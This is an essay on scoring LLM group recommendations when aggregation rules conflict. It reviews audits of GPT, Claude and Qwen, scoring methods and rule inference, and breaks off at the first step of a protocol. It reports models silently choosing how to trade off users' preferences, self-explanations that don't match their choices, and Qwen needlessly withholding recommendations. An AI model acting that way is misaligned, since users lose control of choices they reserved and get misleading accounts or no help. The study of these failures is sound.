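If a model had averaged the ratings without error, its list would have matched the ADD key and scored 1, apart from any effect of ties. Phi4 gave averaging as its method in 97% of its explanations for 25 items, yet it scored 0.91 on both ADD and MPL. Gemma gave averaging as its method in 74% of explanations, but its lists were closer to MPL's. Llama did so in only 21% and had the highest ADD score. As Llama's share rose to 74%, its corrected ADD score fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Du also describes the explanations as a poor match for the recommendations.

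Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models were combining several procedures, such as balancing averages against diversity, which could partly explain why they moved away from ADD on longer lists. But the claims about diversity are hard to take at face value, because the models had only item numbers and four random ratings per item, with no genres or cuisines to vary. A model could have added diversity by including everyone's favourites, but the word is also common in writing about recommendations and may not describe what the models did.

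There are other reasons to doubt the explanations. The prompt asked for something a beginner could understand, which favours a simple account such as averaging even if the model did something messier. It also asked for the recommendation before the explanation. A model that followed this order had already chosen its ten items when it began to explain them, so the explanation can't have guided the choice. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues also question the reliability of models' explanations of whether two database records refer to the same thing. They note that such explanations are attractive because they take almost no effort to produce.

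The existing data would allow a more direct check. For each model and list length, one could compare the ADD scores of lists the model said it made by averaging with the scores of its other lists. If the explanations are informative about what the model did, the first group should be closer to ADD. The published percentages and average scores can't show this because they don't link each explanation to its list.

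## Model choices when two rules conflict

When the models in Waterschoot and colleagues' 2025 study fell short of the ADD key, it was hard to tell whether they had added incorrectly or combined the ratings in some other way. Du's August 2026 audit separates these possibilities by giving each model some prompts that name a rule and some that don't. It tests three newer and more capable models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

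The profiles are the two-person, five-option ones described earlier. Of these, 1,000 have random whole-number ratings and 1,000 come from pairs of MovieLens users who had rated at least five of the same films. Each set has 600 conflict cases and 400 agreement cases. In half of the agreement cases, both users have the same favourite. In the other half, their favourites differ, but ADD and LMS still pick the same option.

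Every model responded to every profile under three prompts, which produced 18,000 answers. In the open prompt, the user asked for a joint recommendation without specifying the rule. In the reserved prompt, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. In the delegated prompt, the user let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation.

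### One profile with two winners

Du prints one of the synthetic conflict cases, with the users labelled "You" and "Other". The last two rows are calculated from the ratings.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

ADD picks C and LMS picks D. D dominates the other three options, so they are easy to rule out. Compared with D, C gives the first user three fewer points and the second user five more.

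With the open prompt, GPT recommended C because it had the highest total rating. With the reserved prompt, GPT explained that one approach led to C and another to D, and asked which the user wanted. With the delegated prompt, GPT and Qwen chose C, while Claude chose D to make the lower rating as high as possible.

Du distinguishes three things that a test could measure here:

- Rule execution is applying a rule that the prompt names. If the prompt says to maximise the lowest rating, the answer is D.
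- Rule choice is settling how to combine the ratings when the prompt names no rule. Anyone who picks C or D has settled this, whether or not they thought about it.
- Authority over the rule is the right to make that choice. The users can keep it or hand it to the model.

A model can apply aggregation rules perfectly and still choose a rule that the users dislike, or choose for them when they wanted to decide themselves.

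### What a single key would have shown

To test whether the models could apply the rules, Du told each model to use ADD, and separately LMS, on 250 of the synthetic conflict cases. All three models were right in all 1,500 trials.

The next table shows how the same models would have scored on the conflict cases with the open prompt, counting only answers that recommended one option.

| Model | Synthetic, ADD key | Synthetic, LMS key | MovieLens, ADD key | MovieLens, LMS key |
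|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 54.2% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 40.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% |

On the synthetic profiles, a researcher with only an ADD key would rank GPT first and Claude last, and might conclude that Claude can't reliably add five pairs of small numbers. A researcher with only an LMS key would rank Claude first and GPT last. GPT's 4.5% would look especially bad, because random guessing among five options would score 20%. But GPT found the LMS winner in all 250 cases when asked for it, and scored below chance here because it consistently chose a different option.

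The two researchers would also disagree about the effect of using real ratings. GPT's score with the ADD key falls by 40 percentage points from the synthetic profiles to the MovieLens ones, which could look like difficulty with half-star ratings, but its score with the LMS key rises almost tenfold. Du doesn't explain the shift. MovieLens users mostly give films three stars or more, so the ADD winner's lead in total rating is probably smaller there, which may have made GPT more likely to choose the LMS winner instead.

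For these models, the difference between the two keys has almost nothing to do with competence. Claude chose an option that was wrong under both rules in only 1.9% of its synthetic recommendations. Every other recommendation in the table was correct under one of the two rules.

### Who may choose the rule

How often the models recommended a single option depended on the prompt and on whether the users' preferences conflicted. The table gives the percentage of answers that recommended a single option, with both sets of profiles combined.

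| Prompt and type of profile | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, conflict | 93.3 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Delegated, conflict | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reserved, conflict | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserved, same favourite | 100 | 98.5 | 82.8 |
| Reserved, different favourites but ADD and LMS agree | 1.0 | 65.3 | 20.3 |

An automated judge classified the answers without seeing which options ADD and LMS picked. People who checked 270 of the answers agreed with the judge at least 98.5% of the time on the features used in the main results.

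When users reserved the choice for themselves, the models almost never overrode them. GPT did so once in 1,200 conflict cases. In nearly every other answer, all three models explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. With the open prompt, the models nearly always made a recommendation, even though they could recognise the choice and leave it to the users when instructed.

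The cases with a shared favourite test whether the reserved prompt made the models less likely to recommend anything at all. GPT and Claude passed this test. Qwen withheld a recommendation in 17% of these cases, which is hard to defend because there was no disagreement to resolve.

The last row is harder to judge. The prompt told the models to consult the user if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices, and another reasonable rule might disagree even when ADD and LMS agree. Suppose two people rate three options (10, 2), (7, 7) and (1, 9). ADD and LMS both pick the second, but MPL picks the first. If MPL is a reasonable rule, the models should ask the user, as GPT tends to do. Otherwise they should recommend an option, which Claude does more often.

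Delegation gave the models permission to choose, but they still chose differently from one another. They picked ADD's winner in these percentages of conflict cases:

| Profiles | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 79.2 | 52.8 | 81.0 |
| MovieLens | 58.3 | 40.5 | 86.0 |

Under the delegated prompt, Qwen moved towards ADD by more than 20 percentage points in both sets, and Claude by 8.5 and 13.1 points. GPT moved away from ADD by 13.8 points on the synthetic profiles and showed no reliable change on MovieLens. All these shifts are relative to the open prompt on the same profiles. The delegated prompt also asked for an explanation, so Du can't attribute them to delegation alone. Models asked to explain their choice might favour a rule that is easy to justify in a sentence, but that wouldn't account for GPT's move away from ADD.

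### When a question is the right answer

A reply such as "C has the higher total, D is fairer to you; which matters more?" gets no credit under an answer key that lists only one option. With the reserved prompt, all three models would score about zero on the conflict cases against either key, even though they did what the user asked. A model that ignored the user and always named C-type options would score 100% on the ADD key.

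The same problem affects the open prompt on a smaller scale. GPT recommended one option in 590 of the 600 MovieLens conflict cases but in only about 530 of the 600 synthetic ones. Counting the other 70 or so answers as errors lowers its score on the synthetic ADD key from 95.5% to about 84%, even though some of them may have been sensible questions.

In a conflict case, asking should clearly count as correct for the reserved prompt, and recommending one option should not. In the delegated prompt, the user has already said that the model may decide, so it should recommend an option rather than ask. The open prompt is harder to score. Someone who asks for a restaurant probably wants a name and may find a question about aggregation tiresome, but they may also not know that the recommendation depends on whether the model prioritizes the group's total enjoyment or its least happy member.

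*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an order of preference for a similar problem. Someone who asks for the return on an Indian mutual fund may hold either of two versions with different fees, and the returns for both are correct. The paper says an assistant should use what it knows about the investor to choose the figure. If it doesn't know which version they hold, it should give both figures with labels, and it should ask only if it has no basis for an answer.

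Yadav and colleagues also measured what happens when a model asks questions too readily. They gave a small open-weight model a prompt that made it compare each question with what the available figures measured. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions to the user rose from 1 to 33 and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. The model also asked a question in 21 of 53 cases where the data were fully labelled and no question was needed.

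For the ten ratings above, a model could do the equivalent of labelling both figures by recommending C, saying that it has the highest total, and mentioning that D would suit the first user better. Someone who disagrees could then switch to D without first answering a question. Du's main results don't show how often the models did this, because Du counted any answer that endorsed C as a recommendation, whether or not it mentioned D, and recorded explanations of the alternatives only for answers that made no single recommendation.

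Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, measured how often models disclose such conflicts in November. They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, and then set ordinary tasks. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of answers. In the tasks, half of the answers never mentioned a conflict, and 45% followed only one role. Among the answers that looked like compromises, 35% favored one role. The conflict is between instructions rather than people's ratings, but the models' failure to mention it resembles what Du found with the open prompt.

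Older models did the same with ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that most of ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could often identify such questions when asked to. When they were just given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

Some newer tests give models credit for asking for missing information. For *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 requests that a model can't settle from its records of the user, for example because the user's preference depends on a context that the request leaves out. They scored whether the model notices the conflict, how confident it is and whether it seeks the missing information. The five models they tested were better at noticing conflicts than at asking useful questions about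 them.

### Inferring a rule from choices

If a model's explanation of which rule it is using is missing or unreliable, a researcher can try to infer the rule from the model's choices. The usual method is to compare how probable those choices would be under each candidate rule.

Suppose a model follows either ADD or LMS but sometimes makes errors. It picks its rule's winner with probability 0.9 and each of the other four options with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025.

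| The model picks | Probability if it follows ADD | Probability if it follows LMS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD's winner in a conflict case | 0.9 | 0.025 | 36 to 1 for ADD |
| LMS's winner in a conflict case | 0.025 | 0.9 | 36 to 1 for LMS |
| Any other option in a conflict case | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 to 1 |
| The shared winner in an agreement case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| Any other option in an agreement case | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 to 1 |

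If the two rules seemed equally likely beforehand, one choice of C in Du's example raises the probability of ADD to 36/37, or 97%. When slips are independent, the ratios multiply, so two such choices favour ADD by 1,296 to 1, while one choice of each rule's winner cancels out. After x choices of ADD's winner and y of LMS's, the ratio in favour of ADD is 36 to the power x − y.

Cases where the rules agree can't show which rule a model is following, no matter how many cases are tested. They still help estimate how often the model makes mistakes, and the calculation requires this estimate. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, argue against assuming that models choose perfectly, because a researcher may then mistake errors for preferences. They estimate both together from a model's moves in games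 about shared resources.

Psychologists have long used similar methods on people. Platzer and Bröder (2012), in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, had 67 students each make 53 judgments about which of two suspects was more likely to have committed a murder. They estimated an error rate for each student under three possible strategies and assigned the student to the strategy that made the answers most probable. They left a student unclassified if the answers were equally probable under two strategies, and counted a student as guessing if the estimated error rate was 40% or more.

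The calculation can be badly misleading, as it is for Qwen. In 555 of the synthetic conflict cases, Qwen picked one of the two winners with both the open and the delegated prompt. With the open prompt, it picked ADD's winner 327 times and LMS's 228 times, which gives a ratio of 36⁹⁹, or about 10¹⁵⁴ to 1, in favour of ADD. But if Qwen had been following ADD with the assumed slips, it would have picked LMS's winner only about 15 times. ADD therefore fits the choices very poorly, and the ratio favours it only because LMS fits even worse.

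Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, simulated 1,000 sets of choices from a strategy that wasn't among the candidates. The usual method still assigned about 85% of them to one of the candidates, and the evidence nearly always looked strong. When the researchers first checked whether each candidate fitted the choices well enough on its own, the method correctly left 95.5% unclassified. The check also left 6% to 10% of the sets unclassified when the true strategy was among the candidates, which seems a small drawback.

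### Unstable choices

Du repeated the same open prompt on 250 conflict cases. GPT changed its choice in 8.0% of them, Claude in 20.4% and Qwen in 10.0%. A model that applied a fixed rule without error would never change its choice, so a single answer is weaker evidence about a model than the 36-to-1 ratio suggests.

The repeats also help explain the split between ADD and LMS. If a model chose at random each time, picking ADD's winner with the same probability s for every profile and LMS's winner otherwise, two answers to the same prompt would differ with probability 2s(1 − s). The table shows this probability, calculated from the shares for the synthetic profiles with a small adjustment for Claude's other choices. The calculation assumes that the 250 repeated cases were typical.

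| Model | Expected changes if every choice were random | Observed changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 9% | 8.0% |
| Claude | 51% | 20.4% |
| Qwen | 48% | 10.0% |

Claude and Qwen changed their choices far less often than this, so something about the profile must have led them to choose ADD's winner fairly consistently in some cases and LMS's in others. Qwen gave the same answer to 90% of repeated prompts, which a model that was guessing wouldn't do. Platzer and Bröder's cut-off would still classify it as guessing, because it departed from ADD 41% of the time.

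GPT's figures are consistent with a model that nearly always follows ADD and occasionally departs from it at random. But each time GPT departed from ADD, it chose LMS's winner, so the departures don't look like ordinary slips spread over the other options.

A model might also alternate between several consistent ways of ranking things. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to repeatedly compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. No single ranking with random noise could explain the models' inconsistencies, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better. One could look for such a mixture in Du's models by repeating each profile dozens of times. Two answers per profile aren't enough to tell whether a model always picks C on that profile or does so 80%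 of the time.

The wording of the prompt also affects the models' choices. When Du presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant, GPT's choices differed from its original ones in 15.2% of cases and Qwen's in 17.6%, both well above the rates when an identical prompt was repeated. Claude's choices differed in 20.0% of cases, which was no higher than its rate for an identical prompt. In a travel setting, choices differed in 14.8% of cases for GPT, 24.0% for Claude and 14.4% for Qwen. Du therefore treats the shares as behaviour under particular conditions, not as a fixed policy of each model.

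### Rules outside the comparison

A choice that matches ADD or LMS may come from a rule that nobody included in the test. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study a family that contains several of the usual candidates. For two people with equal weight, it scores an option by the power mean:

((r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

With p = 1, it ranks options as ADD does. Low ratings count for more as p falls, with LMS as the limit, and for less as p rises, with MPL as the limit. At p = 0, the formula becomes the square root of r₁ × r₂, which ranks options by the product of their ratings, known as the Nash product. Here is what the family does with the two defensible options in Du's example:

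| p | Equivalent rule | C, rated 1 and 9 | D, rated 4 and 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | MPL | 9 | 4 | C |
| 1 | ADD | 5 | 4 | C |
| 1/2 | sum of square roots | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 0 | Nash product | 3 | 4 | D |
| −∞ | LMS | 1 | 4 | D |

Claude's choice of D therefore fits the Nash product, LMS and every other rule with p below 1/2. The tie falls at a different value of p in other profiles. With options rated (10, 4) and (5, 5), for instance, the Nash product ranks the first option higher, 40 to 25, as ADD does. A model that always used the Nash product would pick ADD's winner in some conflict cases and LMS's in others, and would give the same answer every time it saw the same profile. Qwen behaved roughly this way with the open prompt.

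One could test this without rerunning the models by finding the option with the highest Nash product in each of Du's profiles and comparing it with the recorded choice. One could also estimate p directly, as Pardeshi and colleagues do from pairwise comparisons. If each comparison is reversed with probability ρ, the number of comparisons their method needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 times the noiseless number at 10% noise and 25 times at 40%. Even a good estimate might not apply to another prompt, given how far Qwen moved towards ADD when the user delegated the choice.

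MPL is easier to exclude. In a two-person conflict case, it never picks LMS's winner, because ADD's winner always has a higher top rating. The agreement rates given earlier for random ratings imply that MPL picks ADD's winner in about three-quarters of these cases and a third option in the rest. With the open prompt, GPT never picked a third option in the synthetic cases, so it wasn't following MPL.

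Du's profiles can't distinguish LMS from leximin. Leximin uses the other ratings only to break ties on the lowest one, and Du kept only conflict cases in which LMS has a single winner, so the two rules pick the same option in all 1,200. A test that distinguishes them would need profiles in which LMS ties. For example, if two options are rated (4, 4) and (4, 9), leximin picks the second.

Because the users are labelled "You" and "Other", a model might also give more weight to the person it is talking to. In the printed example, that would favour D, which "You" rated 4, over C, which "You" rated 1. Swapping the labels would not change the ADD or LMS winner. If swapping them changed a model's choice more often than repeating the same prompt does, the model would be using a rule that treats the two users differently.

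## Ways to score against several rules

A model's answers don't depend on the answer key, so a researcher can score one set of answers against many rules with almost no extra work. How to use the resulting scores is less obvious.

Masthoff's ten-item table is small enough to try every method on. E and F tie for first under ADD; F wins under LMS; A, E and I tie under MPL; and A wins under plurality. Suppose an answer gets 1 under a rule if it wins or ties for first, and 0 otherwise.

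| Answer | ADD | LMS | MPL | Plurality | Any of the four | Average | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Any other item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random pick | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0 |

### Exact matches

The simplest method is to report a separate score for each rule, as Waterschoot and colleagues did with NDCG. This keeps all the information but gives no overall result. For example, A and E each match two rules, but the scores don't show whether matching MPL and plurality is as good as matching ADD and MPL.

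Waterschoot and colleagues argue that an answer can fail one rule and still be right under another. Taken literally, this suggests giving credit for matching any rule on the list. Under this scoring, item I passes because it is one of MPL's tied winners, even though E dominates it, and a model that picks at random passes 40% of the time.

A stricter method is to find the one rule that best matches a model's answers over the whole test and report the score for that rule. For a single answer, this gives the same result as counting a match with any rule. Over many profiles, a high score is harder to get, because the model can't get credit for following ADD on one profile and LMS on the next. Du's results for the synthetic conflict cases with the open prompt show how much the methods differ. The figures are percentages of the answers that recommended a single option.

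| Score | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches either rule | 100 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Better-matching rule | 95.5 (ADD) | 54.2 (LMS) | 59.2 (ADD) |
| Average of the two rules | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Worse-matching rule | 4.5 (LMS) | 43.9 (ADD) | 40.8 (LMS) |

The three models look almost identical when an answer gets credit for matching either rule. Averaging the scores for the two rules with equal weight has the same effect, because no answer in a conflict case can match both rules, so the average is always half the match-either score.

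Scoring each model by its better-matching rule measures how consistently it follows one of the listed rules. GPT scores highest because it nearly always chose ADD's winner, but a model that always chose MPL's winner would score 100% if MPL were on the list, even if its choices made someone in the group miserable. A model that consistently follows an unlisted rule, such as the Nash product, can score badly. Picking the better of two scores afterwards also raises the result by chance. In a test with only 20 conflict cases, a model guessing among five options would average about 26% on its better rule, although it has only a 20% chance of matching each rule in any one case.

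Scoring each model by the rule it matches less often gives the strangest result, with GPT last because it was the most consistent. A model that always followed one rule would score zero, and the highest possible score, 50%, would go to a model that split its answers evenly between the two rules. If an answer must satisfy all four rules, every item in Masthoff's table scores zero. A worst-case score based on exact matches therefore makes little sense for conflict cases.

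Unequal weights make sense when they represent a known quantity, such as the share of groups that want each rule. Suppose a restaurant service knows that 80% of its groups want the highest total and 20% want to protect the least happy member. If the two kinds of group have similar profiles, an average weighted by those percentages estimates the share of groups that get the option they would want. With Du's figures, GPT would score 77%, Qwen 56% and Claude 46%. If the proportions were reversed, Claude would score 52%, Qwen 44% and GPT 23%.

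But under any such weighting, a model scores best by following the more heavily weighted rule whenever the rules conflict. It would then never satisfy the other 20% of groups in those cases. The service would do better to ask each group what it wants, but a model gets no credit for asking when the score is based on one fixed answer.

### How much an answer loses

Exact matching scores a near miss the same as a very poor answer. An alternative is to measure how many points an answer falls short of the best available option under each rule. ADD compares the total rating, LMS the lowest rating, and MPL the highest.

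| Answer | Sum (best is 26) | Lowest rating (best is 8) | Highest rating (best is 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 26 | 7 | 10 |
| F | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| H | 23 | 6 | 9 |
| I | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| A | 21 | 1 | 10 |

A, E and F all averaged 0.50 with exact matching. Measured by points lost, E and F each lose one point under one rule, while A loses five on the sum and seven on the lowest rating. H matched no rule, but it never loses more than three points. Plurality is measured in first-choice votes, and A has two while E and F have one each. That result favours A, but there is no obvious way to weigh a vote against seven points on Adam's rating.

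The same method gives more detail on Du's printed example, in which C is rated 1 and 9 and D is rated 4 and 4. Exact matching gives each option one success and one failure. Measured in points, choosing C loses three on the lowest rating, and choosing D loses two on the sum. Averaging these losses over all the conflict cases would show whether a model that switches between ADD and LMS does so when following one rule means losing many points on the other.

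These losses are easiest to defend when each rule's figure stays separate. Putting them on one scale involves further choices, and E and F show how much these can matter. Suppose a researcher judges each item by its worst result across ADD, LMS and MPL:

| Scale | E's worst result | F's worst result | Better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points below the best | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Percentage of the best | 87.5% | 90% | F |
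| Position between the worst item (0%) and the best (100%) | 86% | 75% | E |

The last scale also depends on which other items are available. If A, B, C and I weren't on television that night, E's worst result would be 67% and F's would still be 75%, so F would overtake E without anyone changing a rating.

Worst-case scoring can also implicitly give one rule most of the influence over the ranking. When each score is a percentage of the best score under the same rule, LMS sets the worst result for eight of the ten items, because the items' lowest ratings vary widely, from 1 to 8. Item A comes last with 12.5%, behind even C, which John, Adam and Mary rated 3, 8 and 2. Someone committed to LMS would accept that order, but a researcher who chose worst-case scoring to stay neutral between the rules probably wouldn't.

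### Conditions instead of winners

A scorer can also test an answer without computing any rule's winner, by checking conditions that supporters of different rules accept. The most useful condition is that the recommended option must not be Pareto-dominated. In the ten-item table, only A, E and F meet this condition. It correctly rules out I, which passed the match-any test, but it can't rule out A.

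A random pick from the table passes this test 30% of the time. The test gets much easier in larger groups, because an option passes unless another option is at least as good for everybody. With five options and independent random ratings without ties, a random pick passes 46% of the time in a group of two, 81% in a group of four and 99% in a group of eight. Passing therefore means little in a large group, although failing is good evidence that something has gone wrong.

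Masthoff suggests a stronger condition, that everyone's satisfaction should stay above some threshold. Requiring a rating of at least 4 from each viewer would reject A and, together with the Pareto condition, leave only E and F. But supporters of plurality or MPL wouldn't share this condition, since they have already decided that one person's misery needn't rule an option out.

Other conditions need two prompts, like the earlier test of equal treatment, which swaps the users' labels. To test what Masthoff calls positive association, a researcher can raise one person's rating of the option the model chose and ask again. The model should choose the same option, apart from ties. In both tests, changes count against a model only if they are more common than when the researcher repeats the same prompt. Even equal treatment depends on the situation, since Masthoff points out that it may be fair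 to give John more say on his birthday.

The Pareto condition is also a good test of the rules themselves. *Ensuring Fairness in Group Recommendations by Rank-Sensitive Balancing of Relevance* (Kaya, Bridge and Tintarev, 2020) includes among its measures the ratio of the worst-off member's score to the best-off member's. Applied directly to the ratings in Masthoff's table, this ratio would be 5/6 (0.83) for G and 7/10 (0.70) for E, even though all three viewers prefer E. The ratio is useful for describing inequality, but it would be a bad basis for deciding which recommendation is correct.

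### Which rules go on the list

One objection to multi-rule evaluation is that passing gets easier as the list of rules grows, and this is true of the match-any method. With only ADD and LMS on the list, a random pick from the ten items passes 20% of the time. Adding MPL raises this to 40%. Adding approval voting with a threshold of 5 raises it to 70%, because D, H and J now pass too, even though F dominates all three.

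The chance correction used earlier for NDCG can allow for this. A match-any score of 85% becomes 0.75 if a random pick passes 40% of the time, and 0.50 if it passes 70% of the time. But the correction changes only the score, and I still counts as a correct answer. Scoring each rule separately avoids the problem, since adding MPL to the list doesn't make LMS easier to match.

A more serious objection is that a researcher can choose the list of rules to favour a model. Suppose one model answers A and another answers F. On a list of MPL, plurality voting and approval voting with a threshold of 9, the first model scores three out of three and the second scores zero. On a list of ADD, LMS, Borda count and multiplied ratings, the first scores zero and the second scores four out of four. People have proposed all of these rules in good faith, so a reader who saw only one list might not notice anything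 wrong.

Researchers in other fields face the same temptation when they analyse data. A multiverse analysis addresses it by repeating an analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016 in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, which tested a published claim that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and those in relationships. The first of the original studies had found a significant effect (p = 0.012), but only 7 of 120 reasonable ways to prepare the same data gave a significant result.

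*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the method to machine learning and found that claims about which training algorithms work best were highly sensitive to one setting, the learning rate. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) extended it to evaluation, partly to stop researchers from choosing whichever fairness metric makes a model look good. Scoring group recommendations against several rules applies the same idea by varying the aggregation rule that determines which recommendations count as correct.

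The comparison also suggests when results from different keys belong together. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), separates defensible choices from equivalent ones. For example, psychologists can measure performance on a task by the share of correct responses or by a statistic that corrects for bias in how people respond. Both are common and defensible, but they measure different things, so a difference between their results doesn't mean that a finding is fragile.

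ADD and LMS are both defensible, but ADD measures the group's total enjoyment and LMS measures how the least happy member fares. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, the difference isn't noise that averaging would remove. Averaging makes more sense for arbitrary choices within a rule, such as which of several tied items fills the last place in a top ten. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed the same principle in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, which reanalysed a study of German politicians in 960 ways. They reported the results of two statistical models separately because the models estimated different quantities.

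Linde and colleagues also warn against padding the list. They imagine someone who computes the mean of a billion numbers a million times, leaving out a different typical number each time. The results would look very robust because they agree almost perfectly, but only because none of the choices mattered. A group recommendation study could make the same mistake by listing the sum and the average as two rules, since they always agree when everyone has rated everything. At the other extreme, they describe a study with 3.6 billion combinations of choices, which a critic faulted for including so many bad analyses that they obscured the good ones. A list that includes every rule ever proposed would make any recommendation look controversial.

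Overlapping measures can distort a tally of wins too. Kaya and colleagues introduced GFAR, one of the methods that Peska and Malecek later tested, and compared it with five others on ten measures, making 420 comparisons across datasets, group sizes and group types. GFAR did significantly better than every other method in 179 comparisons and significantly worse than at least one in 43. But nine of the ten measures came from three underlying scores, each combined across group members by taking the mean, the minimum and the ratio just described. A method that does well on one underlying score can therefore win on several measures for much the same reason.

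The separate results are more informative than the tally. In groups of eight choosing music, GFAR had the best average NDCG across members, but the fairness rule, FAI, had a significantly better ratio of lowest to highest NDCG.

Fixing the list of rules before running the models removes most of the opportunity to pick rules that favor a particular model. Du chose ADD and LMS in advance and called them "witness rules", meaning that any disagreement between them proves that the ratings alone don't determine the choice, even if other rules are also reasonable. Linde and colleagues note that researchers can abuse the choice of which options to include, and they recommend having independent experts review the list first. In this field, researchers can also publish the profiles and the models' answers, so that a reader who thinks the list is biased can add a rule and rescore everything in minutes.

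### From several scores to a ranking

People who read evaluations often want to know which model is best, and several separate scores may not tell them. Here are three ways to reduce Waterschoot and colleagues' four NDCG scores for 25 items to one number:

| Model | Best of the four | Average | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
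| Phi4 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Gemma comes first in two columns and last in the third. Its lead on the average depends on MPL, since Llama would lead by 0.87 to 0.85 without that rule.

Choosing between these columns is another aggregation problem, with rules in place of people and models in place of television programmes. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) study this problem for ordinary benchmarks, where the "voters" are metrics such as accuracy and speed. They used results for 23 language models on 57 academic subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. When they searched sets of three metrics, they found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

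Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles, but it makes the order of two models depend on which others are included. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but adding Llama 2 to the comparison put GPT-3.5 ahead. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

The same study includes reasons not to abandon rankings altogether. Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but the rankings that real metrics produce are more orderly. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so with three accuracy metrics, and did so 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. ADD, LMS and MPL favour different recommendations, so they probably resemble the mixed metrics more than the three accuracy metrics.

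When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other model. If none exists, they take the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. Applying this method to the 25-item results above, with each rule as one vote, gives a shortlist of Llama and Gemma. These two tie, each winning on two rules, and both beat Phi4 and Mistral. But Llama's win over Phi4 depends on its uncertain lead of 0.01 on ADD.

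A more cautious approach is to rank one model above another only if it does at least as well under every rule and better under at least one. This is the Pareto condition applied to models. Nobody has to agree on weights, because no set of positive weights can put a model behind one that it matches or beats on every score. Phi4 led on all four rules with 75 items, so it ranks above every other model at that list length. Llama never scored below Mistral on any rule at any of the three lengths, although they tied four times. No other pair of models kept the same order throughout.

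Researchers have begun to use this approach for language models more generally. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a way to identify the models that no other model dominates, instead of producing a single ranking. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models on the speed, memory use and energy use of their code. The speed and energy rankings had correlations of 0.91 and 0.97 in two sets of problems, but the researchers reported them separately because the two rankings differed on some tasks and programming languages. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model beat significantly on any of the three measures.

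That finding needs some care, since a model can go unbeaten just because the test is small. On one of the two sets, which had only ten problems, GPT-5.4 mini tied for the lead in speed even though its estimated chance of winning a comparison was only 31%. To claim that a ranking holds under every rule, a researcher therefore needs enough profiles to detect a rule under which it doesn't.

A partial ranking will leave many pairs of models unordered. Someone who has to choose between Llama and Gemma for groups with 25 options can't use it to pick one, but they do learn that the choice depends on whether they care more about giving someone a favourite or sparing someone a bad evening. An average of the four scores would have hidden that trade-off and put Gemma ahead by less than 0.01.

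### A protocol

A researcher testing group recommendations could proceed as follows.

1. Check whether the prompt, or the group it describes, already fixes the rule. If so, score against that rule alone.
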